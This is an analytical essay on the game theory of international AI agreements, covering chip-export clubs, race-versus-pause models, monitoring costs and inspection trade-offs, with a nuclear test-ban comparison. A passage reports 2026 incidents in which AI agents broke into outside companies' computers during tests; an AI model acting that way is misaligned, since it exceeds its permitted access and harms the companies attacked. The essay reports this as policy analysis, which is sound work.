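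On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The absence of the Netherlands from the first ten signatories matters because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, which manufactures many of those chips, was also absent.

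According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the declaration commits its signatories to protect both sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge behind AI, and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks. Signatories promise to cooperate in enforcing their existing rules against undue access to either, and plan five working groups on subjects that include AI adoption and supply chain security. These commitments suit governments that want reliable supplies and a larger AI industry, whereas a safety club would have to ask the same governments to give something up.

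The declaration doesn't name China, and the State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. The Chinese government still objected to what it called exclusive groupings. Its talks with Washington on AI safety have taken place outside Pax Silica. VOA reported in November that the two governments were discussing how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, but that an emergency channel discussed in September was not yet operating. China, whose membership would matter most to a safety agreement after that of the United States, is therefore outside the group best placed to reward it with chips.

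### Whether joining would bring the reward

A penalty gives a state a reason to join only if joining would remove it. If the United States would deny China advanced chips whether or not China accepted safety obligations, the denial gives China no reason to accept them. Members of an agreement that withholds chips from outsiders may find it easy to carry out that threat, because keeping chips from a rival also serves their own security. But for the same reason, the rival may doubt that they would supply it after it joined. The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals raised no such doubt, because its members had little military reason to keep the chemicals from a state that followed the rules.

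Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to develop substitutes. In the ten-state example, suppose outsiders could replace most of what each member withheld, so that they lost 0.3 from each refusal instead of 1, while members still lost nothing by refusing. Each new member would then reduce the gain from joining by 0.2, because outsiders would still gain 0.5 from its restraint but lose only 0.3 from its refusal. Five states would join, and a sixth would gain nothing by joining. Once an excluded state has built its own chip factories, an offer of foreign chips is worth less to it, even if relations improve. If members expect to need the threat of exclusion later for a safety agreement, using it now for other purposes may therefore weaken it.

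The excluded states could also supply one another and refuse to trade with the first club. A state that joined the first club would then lose access to the second, just as members of a club with a trade ban lose their trade with outsiders. If every state traded equally with every other, one club would probably absorb the rest. But states that trade mostly among themselves could stay in a rival club and lose little trade, and an agreement confined to the first club would not restrict their AI programmes.

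States pressed into joining would not necessarily comply poorly. Barrett argues that if members can credibly punish a state for staying out, they can also punish it for violating the treaty, because the worst violation it is likely to commit is to act as it would outside the treaty. Smaller violations need only smaller penalties. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and their threat worked. States would not necessarily resent the pressure either. In Nordhaus's model, every region prefers a club with tariffs and a modest carbon price to having no penalties. Even regions that stay out prefer it, because they benefit from the members' emissions cuts.

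But Barrett's argument holds only if the members discover the violation while the penalty can still affect the violator. Suppose access to chips is worth 3 units a year to a state, and a secret training run would be worth 10. Losing access would outweigh that gain only if the exclusion lasted more than three years. If the run gave the state a decisive lead, later exclusion might not matter to it. A state that joined only for the chips would also care little about the agreement's purpose.

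## How the danger and the prize decide between the views

A government that feared losing control of AI far more than losing the race would not need an offer of chips to hold back, while one that feared defeat more might race whatever others did. The assurance view and the racing view may therefore each be right for governments with different beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner would gain. Several recent models show at what point one view stops applying and the other starts.

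### Four outcomes in one model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state gets 1 if it wins and keeps control of its system, and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. Here *C* measures how bad losing control is relative to the value of a safe win, whereas in the two-state game *C* was the payoff from mutual restraint. When *W* is 1, a *C* of 1 means catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory.

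Pausing carries no risk in the model, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. These include data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Racing also makes a state more likely to beat a rival that has paused. How much it helps depends on the gap in capability between them and on σ, the technological uncertainty. A slight advantage almost guarantees victory when σ is small, but luck matters more and racing helps less when σ is large.

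Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ. A state does better by pausing if *C* is at least:

- [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1, when its rival pauses
- [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1, when its rival races

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A state that races alone then has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The payoffs below are calculations from the paper's formulas:

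| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payoff from racing alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Payoff from pausing alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Payoff if both race | 0.28 | −0.32 | −1.07 |
| Gain from pausing if the rival races | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gain from pausing if the rival pauses | −0.07 | 0.42 | 1.03 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the racing view holds. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and above that, each should pause whatever the other does. Within the assurance game, the trust a state needs in order to pause falls quickly as *C* rises. When *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will too, but when *C* is 5, 20 per cent is enough.

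If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that races alone wins only 68 per cent of the time, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when σ is 0.1 and *W* is 0.7.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by their stable outcomes. In preemption, only a race is stable. In trust, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. In safe harmony, both states pause. In subversion, which does not occur between equals, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

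Under the formulas, equal states' decisions are strategic complements in each of the first three worlds whenever *C* is zero or more. If one state races, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent, and a second racer raises it only to 15 per cent. The first racer adds most of the danger, which was also the condition for complements in Gan's model.

Once σ exceeds about 0.92, the order of the thresholds reverses, and at some values of *C* a state should pause only if its rival races. The decisions would then be substitutes. But both thresholds are below −0.5 by that point, so the reversal matters only if losing control is better than losing the race. If losing control is at least as bad as losing the race, then once σ exceeds about 0.5, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

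Some of these results depend on convenient assumptions. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formulas one of the two states always builds it. A joint pause therefore always ends in a safe superintelligence, and the states lose nothing by waiting for it. A real moratorium might last for decades, or collapse before anyone had solved the safety problem. The model also assumes that the more risk a state takes by racing, the faster it moves. If the risk rises from 15 to 30 per cent, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21, because the rival gets a bigger head start.

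### When one state is ahead

Now give one state a capability lead of 0.2, with σ at 0.1 and *W* at 1 as before. The leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The formulas then give these outcomes:

| Cost of losing control, *C* | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Races | Races |
| 1.35 to 3.56 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 3.56 | Pauses | Pauses |

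In the middle range, the leader can accept the risk of pausing, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to just under 6. But the pause also raises the laggard's chance of winning by racing from 12 to 38 per cent, so the laggard races.

The leader's pause can even weaken the laggard's reasons to pause. At a *C* of 2, the laggard loses 0.06 by pausing if the leader races and 0.09 if the leader has paused. Restraint is a substitute for the laggard until *C* reaches about 2.5, but it is always a complement for the leader. Gan's contested race had the same asymmetry. The laggard races in this range whatever the leader does, but anyone paying it to pause would have to offer more if the leader had already paused.

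It isn't obvious which of these cases fits the United States and China. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. That suggests near parity, though the model has no way to convert months into units of capability. Equal states can sustain a joint pause once *C* passes 1.6, compared with 3.56 when one state leads by 0.2, but a joint race also remains stable until *C* reaches 8.9, compared with 1.35. Whether equal states pause would therefore depend much more on trust.

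The Asia Society also doubts that AGI would be decisive, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If AGI would not be decisive, *W* is well below 1 and a pause is easier to sustain.

### When safety research can catch up

States that choose only once cannot slow down for a while and then speed up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each side can change its speed at any moment. The two sides are profit-maximising firms, and the paper suggests only that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

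Each firm's capability grows at a speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike (the hazard) can increase as the leader moves further above the threshold. If the leader pauses there, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

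A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, since the rival's progress hurts it regardless. These two amounts are the cutoffs for the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time:

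| Effective hazard | Strategies that are stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing, and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever from the safety threshold would be worth the same as under the actual hazard. The middle range resembles an assurance game. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone if the other is committed to racing.

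Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms lose less by keeping to its pace. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4, so a constant hazard of 0.45, which made racing the only stable strategy under the original cutoffs, would rule out perpetual racing. Less expectedly, fiercer rivalry would also lower the first cutoff, from 0.5 to 0.25 if β rose from 1 to 1.5, but would leave the second at 1. A joint race is less profitable when each firm's gains come at the other's expense, so pacing becomes sustainable at a lower level of danger, but a race that has already begun is no easier to end.

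In the pacing strategy, the leading firm slows or stops until the firm behind, running at full speed, catches up. A company may accept this to avoid a disaster, but a government that values the lead itself probably would not, and the model does not give firms that motive. Pacing also fails if the frontier is already too far above the safety threshold, because the leader would then face a long pause that is still dangerous. If two rivals wait too long to slow down, racing may become the better choice for both.

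Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a new system affects profits and danger, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a fixed delay. A firm can use that delay to build a lead that its rival's later response cannot undo. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the first cutoff, holds however long the delay if the hazard is above the second, and holds only up to a maximum delay if the hazard is in between. That maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, according to the paper's formula with the example's numbers and a constant hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. States would need inspectors in each other's laboratories to do the same, which could itself discourage them from joining.

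Firms might also suspect that their rival will never stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in a related model where stopping is permanent. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. A government that wrongly believed its rival was reckless could help cause the race it feared, even if the danger was high enough that two better-informed rivals would stop.

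### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the forum post from August 2026 with the nuclear weapons example, gives a simpler rule. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one state builds it first and keeps control, that state gains as much as its rival loses. If that state loses control, both states suffer a catastrophe that is *m* times as bad as winning is good.

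A state whose rival holds back should then hold back too if the chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + *m*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish state.

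If the rival races, however, a state in the post's model always does better by racing too, unless catastrophe is certain. Only the winner's system can cause the disaster, and each state would be equally likely to lose control if it won, so a state that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The decisions are complements at every level of danger, but a state cannot use the rule to decide whether to trust its rival.

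Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger will not stop a race. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if its system is safe, wins the prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss. Because a state would suffer that loss whoever deployed the system, the loss does not affect its choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so.

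For example, suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. A state would rather deploy first than second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, whether the shared loss is 10 or 100. But it can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 3.75 when the loss is 10, or more than 26.25 when the loss is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Greater danger widens this region, and Tan infers that "warning shots", disasters short of the worst, would not slow the race.

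This comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If the rival would also wait, each state in the suicide region gets zero by waiting and less than zero by deploying, so neither has a reason to deploy first. The region then looks like an assurance game that has settled on its worse outcome, and greater danger widens the range in which mutual waiting is also stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, danger can make restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes states before a race has begun, whereas his describes a race already under way. The two views differ on whether states that are already racing could still come to believe that the other would stop.

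### What leaders believe about the danger

Governments act on their own estimates of the danger and the prize, which outsiders can mostly only infer. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. On the government side, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. (Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.)

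This shows that more people and institutions were taking the danger seriously, but not how any government weighed it against the prize. A state can set up a safety institute and still think falling behind would be worse. The trend was also not uniform, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves whether the conditions for a pause hold today as "a separate question".

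Company heads have been more specific. The August post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. By the post's rule, a 10 per cent chance would justify mutual restraint if the catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. The post also notes that Xi Jinping recently mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but says the significance of his remark is unclear.

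*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. The paper argues that officials in a future race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states with a *C* of 1 accept such a risk, since both race at 15 per cent.

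The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during tests, might have changed these estimates. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. What they were willing to say publicly had changed, but the timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the change, and companies don't decide whether states join agreements. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control, but he was writing in early June, before most of the news about the incidents. The two governments' later talks on AI safety could reflect either greater fear of losing control of AI or a wish to avoid accidents while both kept racing.

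An incident could also make the prize look larger. An AI agent that breaks into a well-defended company is evidence that AI is dangerous and that it would make a useful weapon. Suppose a government responds by raising *C* from 1 to 1.5 and *W* from 0.7 to 1. The threshold for a joint pause between equal states, with σ at 0.1, would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. A pause that had been stable before the incident would no longer be stable, even though the government feared AI more.

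People may also respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback. There was no statistically significant difference between the choices of participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent and those who faced 60 per cent. Their choices depended more on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they were falling behind. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, which should if anything deter people more than a danger they share with a rival. But the players had no common disaster to avoid by cooperating, so the experiment is a poor test of the assurance view.

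### More than two players, and more than one estimate

Roussel and colleagues assume two states because so few have the computing power and talent for superintelligence. They expect pausing to be harder with more states. Extending their formula from two equal states to three raises the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to about 2.5, and extending it to five raises the threshold to about 3.1. A state that races while four others pause starts from a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has more to gain by cutting corners than a state with only one rival, which starts from one in two.

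A state also doesn't choose as a single person would. Ferguson describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government that wanted to pause would first have to stop its own companies. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president facing an election may make choices that hurt the country in the long run. Leaders may also have personal stakes. One reader of the August post objected that superintelligence could let people live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which might lead a leader to accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

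The assumption of a shared estimate is a bigger problem for the case for restraint. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, one state that isn't worried enough can start a race. States may also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about who is likely to cause one. Tan shows that a state that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's expects an extra gain from deploying first, equal to the shared loss times the difference in safety. In the earlier example with a loss of 10, a state that thought its system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. The more it feared catastrophe, the stronger that preference would be. If each state thought its own system was safer, greater fear would make both less willing to let the other go first.

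Talking may not bring the states' estimates closer together. A state with a *C* of 1 gets 0.57 by racing if its rival pauses and only 0.28 if its rival races, so it has an incentive to claim that it is frightened and about to pause. A state that really is frightened would make the same claim, and its rival could not tell the two apart without a way to check what each one did.

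## How the cost of verification changes the incentive to join

A government can check a rival's promise of restraint by counting its chips, reading its power meters and sending inspectors into its data centres. Members of an agreement have to fund these checks and reveal secrets through them, while outsiders do neither. Good checks can make a state more willing to join because it can expect other members to comply, but they can also make it less willing if the expense and loss of secrecy are too great.

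### What two states would pay for monitoring

Gan's agreement game starts with two states in a race. As before, each gets 2.5 if both restrain themselves and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The leader proposes an agreement with a given intensity of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the race continues.

If the follower accepts, each state pays for the monitoring up front, then either pauses its programme or advances in secret. The monitoring intensity, *m*, is the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance, in discoveries per month. Each state pays 27*m*. If inspectors would take ten months on average to discover a secret advance, the intensity is 0.1 and each state pays 2.7.

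Detecting a secret violation helps only if it happens within the response window, the time a complying state has to respond before the violator's advantage becomes decisive. A state that detects the violation in time can restart its own programme, which returns both states to the race with a payoff of 1.0 each. The threat to restart is credible because the complying state would get only 0.6 if it waited. If it detects the violation too late, the violator gets 3.2.

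When its rival complies, a state gets 2.5 by complying too and 3.2 by cheating undetected. Being caught in time lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a state gains nothing by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. With a 12-month window, the minimum inspection intensity that deters cheating is about 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average, and it costs each state 0.86.

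Each state gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with the race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. This limits monitoring intensity to about 0.056, which gives a 49 per cent chance of discovering a violation within 12 months. Deterrence needs only a 32 per cent chance, so the states can reach an agreement that leaves each with a payoff of 1.64.

At the lowest intensity that deters cheating, though, a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Those odds would deter a state only if it valued the agreement almost as much as Gan supposes, and its rival would have to trust that it did. A government might want better protection, but cutting a secret advance's chance of success to 10 per cent would require monitoring six times as intense. This would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

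Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however much monitoring the states pay for. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too, and less on average by complying and hoping the rival's cheating is discovered in time. Two states could therefore sign, pay for inspectors and both advance in secret, and if they expected this, they would do better not to sign.

### Why support for the pause runs out

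In the main example, the follower starts six months behind. It initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan uses this catch-up time as the response window for a secret advance by the follower, and sets the leader's window at 12 months throughout.

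During the pause, neither complying state trains more capable systems, but both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating later would have more compute and would catch up sooner, even though the visible gap had not changed. Inspectors would have to work faster to catch it in time:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Each state's cost of deterring cheating | Each state's payoff after that cost |
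|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Because the payoff from racing is 1.0, the states stop supporting the pause at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither state would pay for them.

If monitoring cost half as much, the states would support the pause through month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would never agree to pause. A leader that needed two months to restart its programme would support the pause only until month 10.9.

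These dates are illustrative. Gan did not estimate the payoffs or the cost of monitoring from evidence, and the date when support ends changes substantially with the inputs. For example, if compute doubles every three months, support ends at month 10.9. If both states also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, support would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would become safer while cheating would not.

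A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to sustain. In one version of the model, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep pausing even if another state violated the agreement, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The states support the agreement only from then until month 10.4.

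Close rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The states could not agree at the original cost, but they could at half that cost. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would have to be at least 4.9 months behind for an agreement to start, even if it had only a quarter of the leader's compute. The Asia Society estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months.

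However, overtaking the leader may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research is much slower, and once ahead, the follower could no longer learn from the leader. The limit of 18.9 months therefore matters only if the follower could do serious harm with a temporary lead.

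*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines how large a head start would tempt a state to cheat. In its model, mutual compliance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If winning the race is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state keeps the agreement as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection would keep that chance close to 50 per cent. If winning were worth 2, the limit would be 56 per cent, and even a small head start could be too tempting.

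### How detection turns substitutes into complements

Without verification, restraint is a strategic substitute in Gan's example, meaning that one state's restraint weakens the other's incentive to restrain itself. The calculation below uses the same payoffs to find how much detection would reverse this effect.

Let *q* be the chance that inspectors discover a violation within the response window, and suppose both states have joined. If its rival complies, a state gets 2.5 from complying and 3.2 − 2.2*q* from cheating, so its gain from complying rather than cheating is −0.7 + 2.2*q*. If its rival cheats, it gets 0.6 + 0.4*q* from complying and 1.0 from cheating, so the gain is −0.4 + 0.4*q*.

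| Chance of timely discovery, *q* | Gain from complying if the rival complies | Gain from complying if the rival cheats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | −0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma, substitutes |
| 16.7% | −0.33 | −0.33 | Prisoner's dilemma, neither |
| 25% | −0.15 | −0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma, complements |
| 31.8% | 0 | −0.27 | Mutual compliance becomes stable |
| 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.21 | Assurance game, complements |

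When *q*, the probability that cheating is detected in time, is below one-sixth, restraint is a substitute, meaning that a rival's compliance makes a state less willing to comply. Above one-sixth, restraint is a complement and a rival's compliance makes a state more willing to comply, but not willing enough to do so until *q* reaches about 32 per cent. Detection has more effect on this choice when the rival complies, because timely discovery reduces a cheat's payoff by 2.2 but saves a complying victim only 0.4.

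Extra monitoring also reduces how much the states need to trust each other. When *q* is just above 32 per cent, a state should comply only if it is nearly certain that its rival will. The confidence it needs falls to 57 per cent when *q* is 40 per cent, and to 36 per cent when *q* is 49 per cent, the most the two states would pay for with a 12-month window. More monitoring therefore makes the agreement safer to rely on but leaves the states with less of the gains from it.

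The states' decisions to join are complements in this game as long as monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating and costs less than 1.5. If monitoring is too weak, both states cheat after joining, and each would have been better off saving the money.

States can also make agreements without paying for verification. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither the US nor the Chinese government had explained how their understanding would work in practice. Such an understanding is easy to join, and it could hold if neither side wants to hand major military decisions to AI anyway, but it gives a state little protection against a rival that does.

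### Sharing the bill among many states

The cost of verification can make joining more or less attractive as membership grows beyond two states. Suppose *k* members equally share the fixed cost *F* of training inspectors and developing equipment for a joint inspectorate. Each pays *F*/*k*, and one more member would lower each existing member's bill by *F*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). If each member instead inspects every other member itself, at a cost of 1 per member inspected, it pays *k* − 1, and every new member adds 1 to its bill.

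| Members, *k* | Share of a fixed cost of 12 | Cost of inspecting each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 1 | 11 |

Suppose membership is worth 2.5 to each state before it pays for verification. With separate inspections, a third state gains 0.5 by joining, but a fourth would lose 0.5, so the agreement stops growing at three members. With a joint inspectorate, the fourth member also loses 0.5, but the fifth gains 0.1 and the twelfth gains 1.5. The tipping point is therefore four members, and someone has to cover the early members' losses. Real inspectorates would also have costs that grow with the number of sites and firms they inspect.

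In Gan's example, two states share the cost of verification. If four states shared the same cost, each would pay half as much, which would extend support for the pause from month 18.9 to month 31.8 if nothing else changed. But the two new members might also have data centres to monitor and programmes that could violate the pause, so the saving would probably be smaller.

Governments could also pay the fixed cost before there is an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that government research agencies, AI safety institutes and philanthropists fund the research, and that companies join pilot schemes. Early funding would spare the first members a large bill, though each government might wait for another to pay.

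A shared inspectorate is only useful to states that trust it, so rivals may prefer to pay for duplicate equipment that each can trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specifications, and chips would stop working if the two processors disagreed. States outside the blocs could also trust the chips, unless the blocs colluded. In the paper's example, security costs rise from 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's price. On $100 billion of chips, that would be an extra $5 billion.

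### Larger fines and better detection

Members might try to save on monitoring by punishing violators more harshly. In Gan's example, a state that cheats loses 2.2 if inspectors catch it in time. Adding a further penalty of 2.2 would halve the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, from 32 to 16 per cent, and reduce each state's initial monitoring cost from 0.86 to 0.39. The added penalty would not harm complying states, because inspectors in the model never make false accusations.

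Inspectors would sometimes be wrong. They might mistake a large scientific simulation for a training run, or a rival might press a weak accusation for political reasons. Even a state that intended to comply would have to count the risk of an undeserved penalty as a reason not to join. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of chip supplies or access to markets.

Suppose a complying member is 2 units better off than an outsider before any fines, and would gain another 5 by cheating. Inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse a tenth of complying members. A fine deters cheating only if a cheat's expected fine exceeds a complying member's by at least 5, so the fine must be at least 5/(0.5 − 0.1), or 12.5. But a state that intends to comply will join only if its expected fine is below 2, so the fine must be less than 2/0.1, or 20. A fine of 25 would deter cheating, but it would also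 keep states that intend to comply from joining.

| Cheats caught | Complying members wrongly accused | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine a complying state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 75% | 10% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 5% | 11.1 | 40 |
| 75% | 30% | 11.1 | 6.7 |

Catching more cheats lowers the fine needed to deter cheating without making membership riskier for honest states. Making fewer false accusations also lowers the fine needed, and it makes membership less risky for honest states. But if inspectors catch more cheats only by accepting weaker evidence, as in the last row, there may be no fine that both deters cheating and leaves honest states willing to join.

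Members could respond to a first suspicion with a closer inspection and reserve the full penalty for confirmed violations. A false alarm would then harm an honest state much less, but the closer inspection might use up much of the time members have to respond.

### What inspectors might learn

Money may be a small part of the burden that verification places on a state. In a 2020 article, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the access that lets one state see that another is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this problem is worst when a state cannot monitor its rival from outside and must enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen together.

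The same chips in a large data centre may do both commercial and military work. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they connect to one another and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state could mobilise compute in a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the harm from exposing secrets. After paying for enough monitoring, each state is 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than in the race. A state would refuse to join if exposing its secrets would harm it by more than that. A leader would often have more to hide than a follower, so it might refuse terms that the follower would accept.

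States can split the cost of an inspectorate, but they cannot split the risk that inspections will expose their secrets. If every member receives the inspection results, each new member may be another government that learns those secrets. This risk could therefore make joining less attractive as membership grows, even as the cost per member falls. The effect would be small if a state worried only about one or two rivals that had already joined.

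The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have given each side more assurance, but also an opportunity to spy.

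Besides the gap between three and seven inspections, the two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed intrusive inspections.

Daley observes that neither number came from the science. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 ambiguous events in a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Whether either chance was high enough depended on what a secret test was worth and what the violator would lose if caught. Opponents of a ban could also point to ways of hiding a test, such as exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, and insist that any remaining doubt was too much.

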